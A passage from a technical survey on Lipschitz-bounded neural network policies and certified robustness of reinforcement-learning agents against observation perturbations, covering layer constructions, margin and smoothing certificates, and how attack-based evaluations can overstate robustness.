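*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses this inequality to calculate better bounds. The method gives each neuron an adjustable positive weight, adds up the weighted inequalities, and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable L. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve reliably. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the bounds were almost equal to the true constants. But the solving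 time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, and training would require solving the problem repeatedly.

Wang and Manchester found a way to avoid solving it. Their **Sandwich layer** places the activation σ between two matrices:

g(x) = √2 · AᵀΨ · σ( √2 · Ψ⁻¹B · x + b ), with AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I.

Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers and b is a bias. A version of the Cayley formula produces A and B from free parameters, and the diagonal entries of Ψ are exponentials of free parameters, so ordinary gradient descent again works without modification.

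The proof that g has a bound of 1 takes only a few lines. Let d be the difference between two inputs, v = √2 · Ψ⁻¹B · d the change entering the activations, and w the change leaving them. Multiplying each neuron's inequality w² ≤ w · v by the square of its entry in Ψ and adding them all up gives

‖Ψw‖² ≤ √2 · uᵀd, where u = BᵀΨw.

The change in the output is √2 · AᵀΨw. Because AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ, its squared length is

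2‖Ψw‖² − 2‖u‖² ≤ 2√2 · uᵀd − 2‖u‖² = ‖d‖² − ‖d − √2u‖² ≤ ‖d‖².

The output therefore never changes by more than the input, even though the individual matrices can have singular values above 1. The earlier example is a Sandwich layer with A = B = I/√2 and Ψ = diag(0.5, 2), which give W₁ = diag(2, 0.5) and W₂ = diag(0.5, 2). Its guaranteed bound is 1 instead of 4.

With ReLU, the absolute value |x| proves that Sandwich layers can represent more functions. The previous example does not, since two identity matrices would produce the same output. Two ReLU neurons can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its Lipschitz constant is 1, but each of the two weight matrices has a largest singular value of √2, so the product bound is 2. If neither matrix may have a singular value above 1, the steepest V shape that a single hidden layer can produce is |x|/2, however many neurons it has. Adding more such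 layers never brings the slope to 1 on both sides. A Sandwich layer with A = (1, 1)ᵀ/√2, B = (1, −1)ᵀ/√2 and Ψ = I computes |x| exactly, with a guaranteed bound of 1.

Wang and Manchester proved the general version of this. A network satisfies the semidefinite bound L if and only if their formula can produce it, and every linear layer with a bound of 1 is a special case. The formula cannot produce networks whose true Lipschitz constant is below L but whose semidefinite bound is above it.

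Brau and colleagues describe two other designs that can represent |x|. One uses activations that sort numbers instead of setting negative ones to zero. The other is a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. Residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz bound of 1 can approximate any single-output function with that bound on a limited region. Nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs, such as a policy that scores several possible actions.

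### Guaranteed and measured sensitivity

Barbara and colleagues trained Pong policies with each type of layer, then used gradient ascent to search for the two nearby images whose outputs differed most relative to the difference between the images. The table gives the largest sensitivity they found, averaged over four training runs.

| Layer | L = 5 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 60 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
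| Spectral normalisation | 1.14 | 2.78 | 6.05 | 24.7 | 42.4 |
| AOL | 1.40 | 2.95 | 7.62 | 15.3 | 17.4 |
| Cayley | 4.56 | 8.99 | 16.6 | 34.8 | 47.0 |
| Sandwich | 4.16 | 6.90 | 12.4 | 28.0 | 42.5 |

The unconstrained network's measured sensitivity reached 738. For the constrained networks, tightness is the share of the allowed sensitivity, L, that the search found them using. At L = 10, it was 0.28 for spectral normalisation, 0.30 for AOL, 0.90 for Cayley and 0.69 for Sandwich. The first two were far smoother than the bound required, and their policies never learned to win the game at this L. At L = 100, even Cayley layers used less than half of the allowance, probably because a good Pong policy doesn't need more sensitivity. Low tightness therefore suggests a wasteful construction only when the bound is small enough to limit the policy. The search can miss the worst pair of images, so the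 true tightness may be higher.

Cayley layers give tighter Lipschitz bounds than Sandwich layers, but Sandwich layers can represent more functions. Cayley layers are orthogonal, so they must preserve distances between inputs even when this doesn't help, whereas a Sandwich layer's output can change as fast as the bound allows in some regions and more slowly in others.

The ranking is different for image classifiers. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) collects certified accuracy results on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way under any change up to a given size. For ℓ2 changes up to 36/255, it was 29.2% with Cayley layers, 33.7% with AOL and 35.3% with Sandwich. The AOL network had 136 million parameters and the others fewer than 30 million, so the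 comparison does not isolate the effect of the layer. The paper also reproduces a comparison of seven constructions, including Cayley, trained with extra computer-generated images. All seven scored between 47.4% and 49.1%. The choice of layer seems to matter much less when there is plenty of training data.

### SortNet and the ℓ∞ norm

The layers above limit the change in the ℓ2 norm, which is a poor fit for an attacker who may shift every pixel slightly. In the earlier example, where 10,000 pixels each change by 0.01, an ℓ2 bound of L lets the output change by as much as L, but an ℓ∞ bound of L allows only 0.01 · L.

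Nie, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, built policies with an ℓ∞ bound from an architecture called SortNet. Each neuron computes

output = wᵀ · sort( |x + b| ), with wᵢ = (1 − ρ) · ρ^(i−1).

The neuron adds a separate bias to each input, takes absolute values, sorts them from largest to smallest, and sums them using fixed weights. Each weight is ρ times the one before, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the biases. For example, if ρ = 0.5, the inputs are (0.9, −0.2, 0.4) and the biases are (0.1, −0.3, 0), then the sorted values are 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the output is 0.675.

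Adding a bias does not alter the difference between two inputs, and taking absolute values cannot increase it. If no number changes by more than 0.1, then neither does the largest, the second largest, or the value at any other position in the sorted list. The weights add up to less than 1, so the output cannot change by more than 0.1 either.

SortNet is awkward to train by reinforcement learning. Its neurons never output negative values, so an offset builds up from layer to layer, and the network has to subtract each layer's average output to remove it. That average keeps changing as the agent learns, because the agent keeps reaching new situations. Nie and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary policy first, recorded its decisions, and trained a SortNet policy to copy them. They did this only for tasks with a fixed list of actions.

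### Penalties that encourage smoothness

A smoothness penalty leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the training loss. One example penalises the gradient of the log-policy, which measures how quickly the probability of the chosen action changes with the observation:

penalty = λ · E[ ‖∇ₛ log π(a|s)‖² ].

The average runs over the states and actions in the training data, and λ sets the penalty's strength. If the policy draws a torque from a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and a fixed standard deviation σ, averaging over the torques gives λ · E[ ‖∇μ(s)‖² ] / σ². The penalty therefore pushes down the slope of the mean torque at the states the agent visited.

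A gradient penalty limits the slope only at the states where it is computed, so the slope can be huge elsewhere. Suppose the training data contain pendulum states with a sine of 0.02 and of 0.06 but none in between, and the policy outputs +1 below 0.04 and −1 above it. The slope is zero at both states, so the penalty is zero, but a sensor error of 0.03 at the first state reverses the torque. Real training data are denser than this around the states an agent often visits, and a penalty usually makes the policy smoother there. But an attacker can produce readings that the agent never encountered in training. SA-Reg covers a small region around each visited state instead of a single point, but it doesn't constrain the policy outside those regions either.

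The penalty works with any network, and λ lets the policy change sharply where the return depends on doing so, whereas an architectural bound limits the rate of change everywhere. Researchers have used such penalties to keep walking robots from jittering.

A penalty on the weights affects the network's output for every input. The method that Brau and colleagues trace to Parseval networks adds (β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss for each layer, which pushes the weight matrix W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. Multiplying the layers' largest singular values gives a bound on how fast the output can change that holds for every input. However, the designer learns the bound's value only after training, and it may be large.

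ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, made a penalty of this type cheap by checking each layer only along a few random directions. Their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, had a bound of 13.6 and an accuracy of 83%. On ImageNet, with its much larger photographs and 1,000 classes, a standard 18-layer network reached 63% but its bound was 65,464. At that value, a change of ℓ2 size 0.001 could still move the output by 65. Because of the random directions, the bound also holds only with high probability, although an exact calculation of the singular values after training would settle it.

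Penalising the tighter semidefinite bound is harder. The method in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (Yin and Lesage-Landry, 2026) starts from a trained network, freezes its output weights and on/off patterns, and solves for the remaining weights exactly. The result is never worse than the starting network on the penalised objective, but the method works only for networks with a single hidden layer.

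### Larger networks

Pendulum policies are small. Barbara and colleagues used four Sandwich layers of 21 neurons and gave the unconstrained policy 32 neurons per layer, so that both had about the same number of trainable parameters. Until recently, networks with a guaranteed Lipschitz bound stayed small by modern standards, and adding parameters soon stopped helping.

Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt architecture has up to 2 billion parameters and a guaranteed Lipschitz bound of 1. It stores orthogonal matrices directly, rather than computing them from free parameters at every forward pass, and updates each one by multiplying it by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. Since each update is small, a short series approximates this second matrix well and adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. Small errors accumulate, so training replaces each stored matrix with the nearest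 orthogonal one once per pass through the data.

LipNeXt also drops convolutions. Hu and colleagues proved that a filter acting on one channel of an image preserves all distances only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can only shift the image, with or without flipping its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices for mixing. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

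On ImageNet, the 2-billion-parameter version of LipNeXt classified 57.0% of images correctly and certified 41.2% against ℓ2 changes up to 36/255. The best earlier network, with 86 million parameters, had certified 37.6%, or 40.7% with extra generated images. A second model, trained for changes up to 1, classified 41.0% correctly and certified 22.4%, compared with 14.2% before. Nearly half of the images it classified correctly therefore had no certificate for changes of that size. Larger versions kept improving, and on a subset of 400 classes, quadrupling the network's width raised certified accuracy for changes up to 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Brau and colleagues add that the guarantee now depends on the computer's arithmetic, because LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers.

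Transformers, the networks behind language models, are harder to constrain. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input together, and products have no Lipschitz bound. For example, the slope of x² is 2 at x = 1 and 200 at x = 100. One fix replaces the product with a squared distance. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound doesn't depend on the size of the input but still depends on the length of the text. Residual connections are also a problem because they add each block's output to its input. Even a block with a bound of 1 can then double a change in the input, and 12 in a row can multiply it by up to 4,096.

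Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, replaced the sum of input and output with a weighted average, scaled down the attention scores, and removed the usual normalisation layers. They also limited the size of every weight matrix after each training step. A model with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, predicted 60% of the next characters or tokens correctly with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A model with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, did much worse under a tight bound.

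| Model | Guaranteed bound | Correct next-token predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | none | 39.4% |
| Largest allowed weight norm 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| Largest allowed weight norm 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Largest allowed weight norm 16, four times as much text | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |

Newhouse and colleagues measure changes by the largest root-mean-square change in any one token, so their bound of 10 is not the same as L = 10 in the ℓ2 norm. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is too large to give a useful guarantee in any norm. It may be extremely loose, since the largest internal value in that model on a test batch was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. But small internal values do not show how sensitive the output is.

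*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* presents a different design. When the context is fixed, its Lipschitz constant with respect to the query, the part of the input used to look up information in the context, is provably at most 1. The bound with respect to the context is finite. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified to withstand changes as large as convolutional networks can.

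## What does a Lipschitz bound prove about an agent's behaviour?

A Lipschitz bound L directly guarantees something about a single decision. If the policy outputs a torque, a sensor error of size ε changes that torque by at most L·ε. If the policy picks from a fixed list of actions, the network scores each action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one, so an error matters only if it changes which action scores highest. Guarantees about the return are harder to obtain.

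### When an error cannot change the action

The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, determines how much error a decision can withstand. In a SortNet policy, each score has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound of 1, so an error of size ε can lower the highest score by at most ε and raise any other by at most ε. The action therefore cannot change if the margin is larger than 2ε. Nie and colleagues express this as a radius: an error smaller than half the margin cannot change the action. If a Pong policy's two highest scores are 0.62 for "up" and 0.50 for "down", the margin is 0.12 and no error smaller than 0.06 can change the move. The certificate takes almost no extra computation because the agent has to compute the scores anyway.

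An ℓ2 Lipschitz bound of L means that an input perturbation of ℓ2 size at most ε changes the vector of action scores by at most L·ε in ℓ2 norm. The attacker narrows the margin between the best score and the runner-up most by lowering the first and raising the second by L·ε/√2 each. The action therefore cannot change if the margin exceeds √2·L·ε, which is about 0.57 when L = 4 and ε = 0.1. Even when the margin is smaller, an attack may not exist, because the network's true sensitivity may be well below its bound.

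You can't tell how robust a policy is from L alone. Multiplying every score by 10 multiplies both L and the margins by 10, but the agent makes the same decisions and is as easy to fool as before. A policy becomes more robust only when its margins grow relative to L. Nie and colleagues therefore add a loss term that widens each margin up to a set threshold. They apply it only in states where the SortNet policy chooses the same action as the policy it copies, to avoid widening the margin around a wrong action.

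### The cost of the wrong norm

An Atari agent typically receives four greyscale frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If an attacker changes every number by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is √28,224 · ε = 168ε. A policy with an ℓ2 bound of L needs a margin above √2 · 168 · L · ε, or about 238·L·ε, to certify a decision against this attacker. For the pendulum's three readings, the factor of 168 falls to √3, or about 1.7.

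The ℓ2 certificate restricts the policy heavily because it must cover every change within its ℓ2 radius, including many that an ℓ∞ attacker cannot make. Suppose two Pong observations call for opposite moves and differ only in the position of the ball. If the ball covers two pixels, moving it turns two pixels off and two on in each of the four frames, so 16 pixels change and the ℓ2 distance between the observations is √16 = 4. A policy that gets both right cannot have ℓ2 certificates with radius larger than 2 around both, because the certified regions would overlap. An ℓ2 radius of 2 covers an ℓ∞ attacker with ε = 2/168, or about three grey levels. In the ℓ∞ norm, the two observations are 1 apart, the distance from black to white, so certificates of up to 0.5, about 127 grey levels, are possible in principle.

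### Margins must vanish somewhere

In many tasks, no useful policy has the margin that Nie and colleagues sought, at least 2ε in every state. Suppose the scores change continuously with the observation, and the best-scoring action is "left" in one state and "right" in another. If a continuous path of possible states joins the two, the best-scoring action has to switch somewhere along it, and at that point two actions tie and the margin is zero. Any policy with continuous scores on a connected set of states, meaning a set that does not split into separate pieces, has zero margin in some state unless it always takes the same action.

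The pendulum can start at any angle, so its states form a connected set. But a video game can show only a finite number of images, so the policy can switch actions in the gaps between them. A Pong policy could therefore have a positive margin in every frame the game can produce, though nothing guarantees that training will find such a policy.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) recorded the smallest margin over 10,000 games of CartPole, a task in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. It was zero for agents trained by two standard methods. Their own method, CAMP, trains specifically for wide margins, but its smallest margin was never above about 0.0002. These networks had no Lipschitz bound, so the margins cannot be converted into certified errors. Even with an ℓ∞ bound of 1, a margin of 0.0002 would protect against errors of only 0.0001.

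A tie between two actions' scores would be harmless if each score equalled the best return still available after that action, because the two actions would then be equally good. With an ℓ∞ bound of L, an attacker could then make the agent choose an action worth at most 2·L·ε less than the best one, so the total discounted loss could not exceed 2·L·ε/(1−γ). But learned scores only approximate these values, and Nie and colleagues train theirs to copy another policy's choices, not to predict returns. A narrow margin in such a network doesn't show how much return a mistake would lose.

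### From single actions to the return

If every decision in an episode had a certificate, the attacker could not change any of them and the return would stay the same. But if certificates cover 99% of decisions and the uncovered ones occur at random, a 200-step episode has only a 13% chance of being fully covered. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) point out in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* that a single uncovered step is enough to make this kind of guarantee on the total reward empty or impractical to compute.

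The alternative is to let actions change and limit the lost return. The inequality behind SA-Reg does this for any policy, however it was made smooth. Andam and colleagues' corrected version limits the loss to 2·R_max/(1−γ)² times the average change in the action probabilities, measured by total variation. The proof adds two losses. Worse actions can earn less reward in the states the agent would have visited anyway, which contributes 2·R_max/(1−γ), and they can lead the agent to other states, which contributes 2γ·R_max/(1−γ)². The original version left out a factor of 1/(1−γ) in the first term, so with R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99 its constant is 19,802 instead of 20,000. The difference is small, but the original limit is too low to be guaranteed, and the return theorem of Nie and colleagues still uses the old constant.

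With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the inequality is informative only if the average change in action probabilities is below 1−γ = 0.01. Rescaling the rewards doesn't change this threshold. A Lipschitz bound small enough to meet it is very restrictive. Suppose the pendulum policy draws its torque from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. With L = 4 and ε = 0.1, an attacker can shift the mean by 0.4, which changes the action probabilities by up to 0.31. To keep the change below 0.01, L·ε must be below about 0.0125, so L would have to be below about 0.125.

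More careful mathematics could not improve the threshold much without assumptions about the task. For example, an agent might earn 1 point per step until its first wrong action and nothing afterwards, with a discounted return of 100 when there is no attack. An attacker who causes a wrong action with a probability of only 0.01 per step cuts that return to about 50. Any inequality that covers all tasks has to allow for this one.

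For policies that choose from a list of actions, *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) bounds the change in the action probabilities by (m²/2)·L·ε, where m is the number of actions. The bound assumes that the network turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function. For an Atari game with 18 actions, the factor m²/2 is 162. If L bounds changes in the scores in the ℓ∞ norm, a direct calculation gives ½·L·ε for any number of actions. With two actions, for example, the probability of each depends only on the gap between their scores. An error changes that gap by at most 2·L·ε, and the probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the gap.

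With L = 1 and a single grey level of error, the probabilities then change by at most 0.002, and the return inequality limits the loss to about 39 of the possible 200. This guarantee is meaningful, but it applies only to a policy that can barely react to what it observes. No two images are more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so the gap between two actions' scores varies by at most 2 over all images. With two actions, the widest possible range for the probability of moving up is 27% to 73%. The agent could instead always take the highest-scoring action, but then any change of action counts as a change of 1 in the probabilities.

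### Environments that respond smoothly

The same problem affects continuous actions. If a policy always outputs one exact torque, then a torque of 1.000 and a torque of 1.001 count as completely different actions, because neither policy ever produces the other's torque. Wu and colleagues therefore measure the distance between the actions themselves and assume that the environment is smooth. Changing the action or the state by a distance d may change the reward by at most L_r·d and the probabilities of the next state by at most L_P·d. With rewards between 0 and R_max, the lost return is then at most

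[ 1/(1−γ) ] · [ L_r + γ·R_max·L_P/(1−γ) ] · L · ε.

If L_r, L_P and R_max are all 1 and γ = 0.99, the factor in front of L·ε is 10,000. No attack can reduce the return by more than 100, so the bound is informative only if L·ε is below 0.01. In an environment with an L_P of 0.01, the factor would be about 199, and the bound would be informative for L·ε up to 0.5.

However, L_P is based on the probabilities of next states, and in a deterministic simulator two slightly different torques usually lead to two slightly different next states. Each of those states has probability 1 under one torque and 0 under the other, so the two distributions are as far apart as possible however close the states are, and no finite L_P exists. The theorem therefore does not cover the simulated robots in Wu and colleagues' experiments, which move deterministically once an episode has started.

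The constrained policies still did better under noise. Wu and colleagues used behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded actions, and added a penalty that pushes the network's Lipschitz bound down to a target. With reading errors of up to 0.03, a simulated humanoid with a target of 5 had a worst return of 3,548 over three kinds of noise, against 2,348 for a plain copy. Without noise, its return was 5,313, against 5,399 for the plain copy. On Walker2d, a target of 30 raised the worst return from 1,394 to 2,268. Both worst returns varied by more than 1,000 points between episodes. Setting the target too low reduced the return without noise.

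Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, use an assumption that suits deterministic systems better. They compare the next states themselves, which may differ by at most b for each unit of difference in the action. They also assume that the expert steadily steers the system to a target state. Let ρ, a number below 1, be the factor by which the expert shrinks the distance to the target at each step, and let e be the largest difference between the expert's action and the copy's. In the long run, the copy's path stays within

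b · (L·ε + e) / (1−ρ)

of the expert's path, provided the errors are small enough to keep the system in the region that the demonstrations cover. The discount factor does not appear here, because the system recovers from each error and the damage does not accumulate forever.

Reducing L makes L·ε smaller, but it makes e larger once L falls below the expert's Lipschitz constant. In one experiment, the expert steered a vehicle along a path and had a constant of 0.51. A copy with L = 1 reproduced the expert exactly. A copy with L = 0.1 followed the path poorly even with perfect readings. Reading errors of up to 0.5 hardly affected this copy, but they made the expert noticeably worse. For a two-wheeled robot, the expert's constant was 16.65, so no single value of L suits both tasks.

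Al Makdah and colleagues measure robustness by how much a policy's cost rises when its readings are wrong, and they conclude that a policy can become more robust only by performing worse when its readings are correct. By this measure, a policy that ignores its readings is perfectly robust. If robustness is instead measured by how far the system ends up from its target, a policy with a smaller L can be less robust.

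### A policy can be too smooth

Consider a system with a single number x as its state, which the agent should keep at 0. If the agent does nothing, x grows by 20% at every step. The agent reads x with an error v of at most ε and pushes back in proportion to the reading:

x′ = 1.2x + u, with u = −k(x + v).

The policy's Lipschitz constant is k. Substituting u gives x′ = (1.2 − k)x − kv. Old errors die out only if 1.2 − k lies between −1 and 1, so k has to be between 0.2 and 2.2. When it is, the worst error the attacker can sustain is

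k·ε / (1 − |1.2 − k|).

| k | Largest change in one action | Worst steady error in x |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1ε | none: x grows without limit |
| 0.3 | 0.3ε | 3ε |
| 1.2 | 1.2ε | 1.2ε |
| 2 | 2ε | 10ε |
| 2.3 | 2.3ε | none: x swings ever wider |

The policy with k = 0.1 is the most robust in the table when judged only by single actions, but it loses control even with perfect readings unless x is exactly 0. The policy with k = 1.2 keeps x closest to 0 under attack. With k = 0.3, each false reading changes the action very little, but the agent corrects so weakly that a constant false reading pushes x far from 0. With k = 2, the agent overcorrects. An attacker who reverses the sign of the error at every step makes it overshoot further each time, until x swings between −10ε and 10ε.

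If L is below 0.2, no policy within the bound can stabilise the system. If L is 2, the policy may still use k = 1.2, because L is only an upper limit. A large L is therefore harmless by itself, but it does not prevent training from reaching a gain that is too high.

The pendulum also requires a minimum Lipschitz constant. Farama's version is a uniform rod 1 metre long that weighs 1 kilogram, with gravity set to 10 m/s². When the rod leans, gravity exerts a torque of 5 newton-metres times the sine of the angle. To hold the rod upright, the policy's torque has to rise faster than that as the rod leans, so its Lipschitz constant must be above 5 in these units. No policy with the L = 4 of the earlier examples could keep the rod balanced. Even with the smallest workable constant, a reading error of 0.1 can therefore change the policy's torque by more than 0.5 newton-metres, a quarter of the motor's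 maximum.

### Certifying a whole episode with random noise

Randomised smoothing, first developed for classifiers, gives a lower bound on the return itself and works with any network. Kumar and colleagues adapted it to agents as policy smoothing, which adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the agent acts. The attacker has a total ℓ2 budget B for the whole episode and can use it when it does the most harm, for example when the ball in Pong is close to the paddle.

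The noise already makes each observation uncertain, so an attack that is small compared with σ can only slightly change the probability of any outcome. Let p be the probability that the noisy agent reaches a return of at least C when nobody attacks it. Under any attack within the budget, this probability is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If p is 0.9, σ is 0.4 and B is 0.2, the agent still reaches C with a probability of at least 0.78. With B = 0.8, the guarantee falls to 0.24. Repeating the calculation for many values of C gives a lower bound on the expected return.

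For a classifier, the proof is simple because the attack shifts the whole cloud of noisy images by a fixed amount. An attacker facing an agent can choose each error based on how the noise has affected the episode so far, so the noisy observations no longer form a shifted cloud. Kumar and colleagues proved that this ability to adapt does not weaken the guarantee. For the bound, the worst attacker uses the entire budget to change one number in the first observation. They also constructed a task and policy for which the bound is exact, so no better formula is possible without knowing more about the task.

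This certificate allows individual actions to change, as long as the total reward does not fall too far. On Pong and CartPole, the smoothed agents' guaranteed average score was higher than the score undefended agents achieved under a practical attack.

Wang and colleagues use the fact that the expected return of a smoothed policy is a Lipschitz function of the errors, with a constant of √(2/π)·(range of returns)/σ. In a CartPole task with returns between 0 and 200 and σ = 0.4, the constant is about 399, so a total error of 0.2 lowers the expected return by at most 80 points. They describe this estimate as loose. Applying Kumar and colleagues' formula to every threshold reduces it to about 40. The bound L of a policy network, by contrast, limits the return only through the weaker inequalities above.

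### What the noise certificate costs

The exact value of p is unknown, so researchers estimate it by having the agent play many games. Wang and colleagues used 10,000 games for each certificate. On CartPole, this takes up to 2 million steps, four times the 500,000 they allowed for training. The estimate must also account for sampling error. For games with many possible scores, they use a general inequality that, at 95% confidence, subtracts about 0.014 from each estimated probability after 10,000 games. Because of this subtraction, the certified probability drops to one half when the budget reaches 2.2σ, even if every game succeeds. With 1,000 games, it drops to one half at 1.7σ.

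A larger σ protects against larger attacks but makes the agent play worse, because it has to act on noisier observations. The usual remedy is to train with the same noise. CAMP also widens the margin between the two best actions during training. Widening it directly made the agent overestimate its future rewards, so Wang and colleagues trained a second network in the ordinary way and had the main one imitate its choices. On a version of CartPole that shows the agent five successive observations, CAMP doubled the certified return at σ = 0.4 for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. The gains were smaller on Atari games. On most tasks, training took about twice as long as with noise alone (27.9 GPU hours instead of 12.7 on Pong, for example).

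Other researchers have widened the range of guarantees. *CROP* (2021) adds noise to the whole sequence of observations to bound the mean or a chosen percentile of the return, and smooths each state separately to get an absolute lower bound. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds the lower bound on the mean return directly by optimisation. Li and colleagues (2026) certify lower bounds for objectives that penalise risky outcomes. They found that training an agent to be more risk-averse first raises the certified bound and then lowers it, because the policy becomes too cautious. Their method covers every ℓp norm except ℓ∞, which most attacks on agents use.

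Smoothing certificates are hard to compare with the usual tests because they use a total budget, while the usual tests set a budget per step. On Pong, CAMP's advantage was clearest for total budgets between 11 and 64, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Shifting every pixel of one 84 × 84 frame by a single grey level has an ℓ2 size of 84. The attack that turned a 21–0 win into a 21–0 loss made a shift of up to that size at every step of the game.

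## How is robustness measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most experiments on robust agents report the natural return and the lowest return under a few attacks with a fixed budget ε. Weak attacks can leave this lowest return well above the true worst case. Lipschitz-bounded policies are especially likely to get scores that overstate their robustness, because researchers built and tuned the strong attacks on ordinary networks.

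### The common tests

The simplest test runs PGD at every step to push the agent's action as far as possible from the one it would otherwise take. Zhang and colleagues call their version the maximal action difference attack.

Their other attack, Robust Sarsa, also works one step at a time but looks for bad actions instead of merely different ones. Earlier attacks judged actions with the critic, the network that estimates future reward during training. This fails if the critic is inaccurate, or so jagged that its gradient gives no useful direction. PPO's critic also rates only states, not actions. For Robust Sarsa, the tester freezes the policy, records episodes, and trains a new network Q to predict the return that follows each action, by minimising

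Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ · Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]².

The first sum fits the predictions to the rewards the agent received. The second keeps Q smooth so that its gradient is reliable. The attack then searches for the false reading ŝ that minimises Q(s, π(ŝ)), the value in the true state s of the action the agent takes when it sees ŝ.

SA-RL and PA-AD train an attacker by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return over the whole episode. For both of these attacks and Robust Sarsa, the tester has to train a new network for each agent, and the result depends on the training settings. Sun and colleagues trained 50 PA-AD attackers and 30 Robust Sarsa networks and reported the strongest of each. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes about 70 training runs per agent.

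The certified action rate, which is measured without running an attack, is the share of actions in an episode that provably no perturbation within ε can change. Zhang and colleagues computed it for Atari agents trained with guaranteed output limits, at a budget of one grey level. It was 100% on Pong, so no perturbation within that budget could have changed the scores of the games they played, and 98.4% on BankHeist. On RoadRunner it was 47.5%, although a 50-step PGD attack did not lower the return (44,678 with the attack and 44,638 without it). Either most of the uncertified actions were safe and the proof was too weak to show it, or PGD missed ways to change them.

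The rate counts every action equally, including the many that hardly matter, and it covers only the path the agent takes without an attack. It doesn't work for continuous actions because, as *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) points out, no radius guarantees that the action stays the same. Testers can instead bound how far the action moves. If a policy has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, a perturbation of size ε moves the action by at most L·ε.

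### The largest change is not always the most harmful

Sun and colleagues proved that attacks which plan one step at a time can miss the strongest attacker. Their construction needs only two decisions. Suppose a robot chooses between a road, which gives a reward of 6, and a bridge, which gives 10 if the robot keeps its balance and 0 if it falls. It picks each route half the time and keeps its balance with probability 0.8, so the bridge gives 8 on average and the expected return is 7. An attacker can shift each of the two probabilities by up to 0.4.

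On the bridge, every attacker lowers the chance of balancing to 0.4, so crossing is worth only 4. The strongest attack sends the robot there as often as possible, with probability 0.9, which gives an expected return of 4.2. But Robust Sarsa's Q network values the bridge at 8, because its estimate leaves out any interference after the current step. The Robust Sarsa attack therefore steers the robot towards the road, and the return is 5.8. An attack that maximises the change in the action probabilities could push the robot either way, since a shift of 0.4 is equally large in both directions.

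The gap can be enormous in practice. Sun and colleagues tested three robustly trained agents on Ant with ε = 0.15.

| Agent | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| ATLA | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

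The maximal action difference attack left the SA-Reg agent with a higher return than it had without an attack, while PA-AD made its return negative with the same budget. This is less surprising given that SA-Reg's training penalises the same quantity that the first attack tries to maximise, so the test mostly confirms that training worked as designed. A Lipschitz bound limits that quantity too, so a policy with a small L will do well on this test almost by construction, whatever a planned attack might do to its return.

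Learned attacks can also make an agent look more robust than it is. On Atari, SA-RL usually failed to learn. It left an undefended RoadRunner agent with 43,615 of its 46,278 points, while PA-AD reduced it to 0. If SA-RL had been the only attack, the agent would have looked very robust. Li and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Korkmaz in which agents trained to be robust still failed against perturbations that were not tailored to their policies.

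### 2,328 attackers for each agent

Andam and colleagues published the largest evaluation so far in September 2026, together with their own method, Advis. They tested agents from six training methods on three simulated robots. All the agents were ordinary networks with two layers of 64 neurons. Each agent faced 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa attackers, from three runs of each of 776 settings.

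The settings include learning rates, the amount of random exploration and, for Robust Sarsa, the weight λ of the smoothness term. Evaluating one agent on one robot took about 1,382 CPU-hours (935 for PA-AD, 275 for SA-RL and 172 for Robust Sarsa). Training an agent took only one to five hours.

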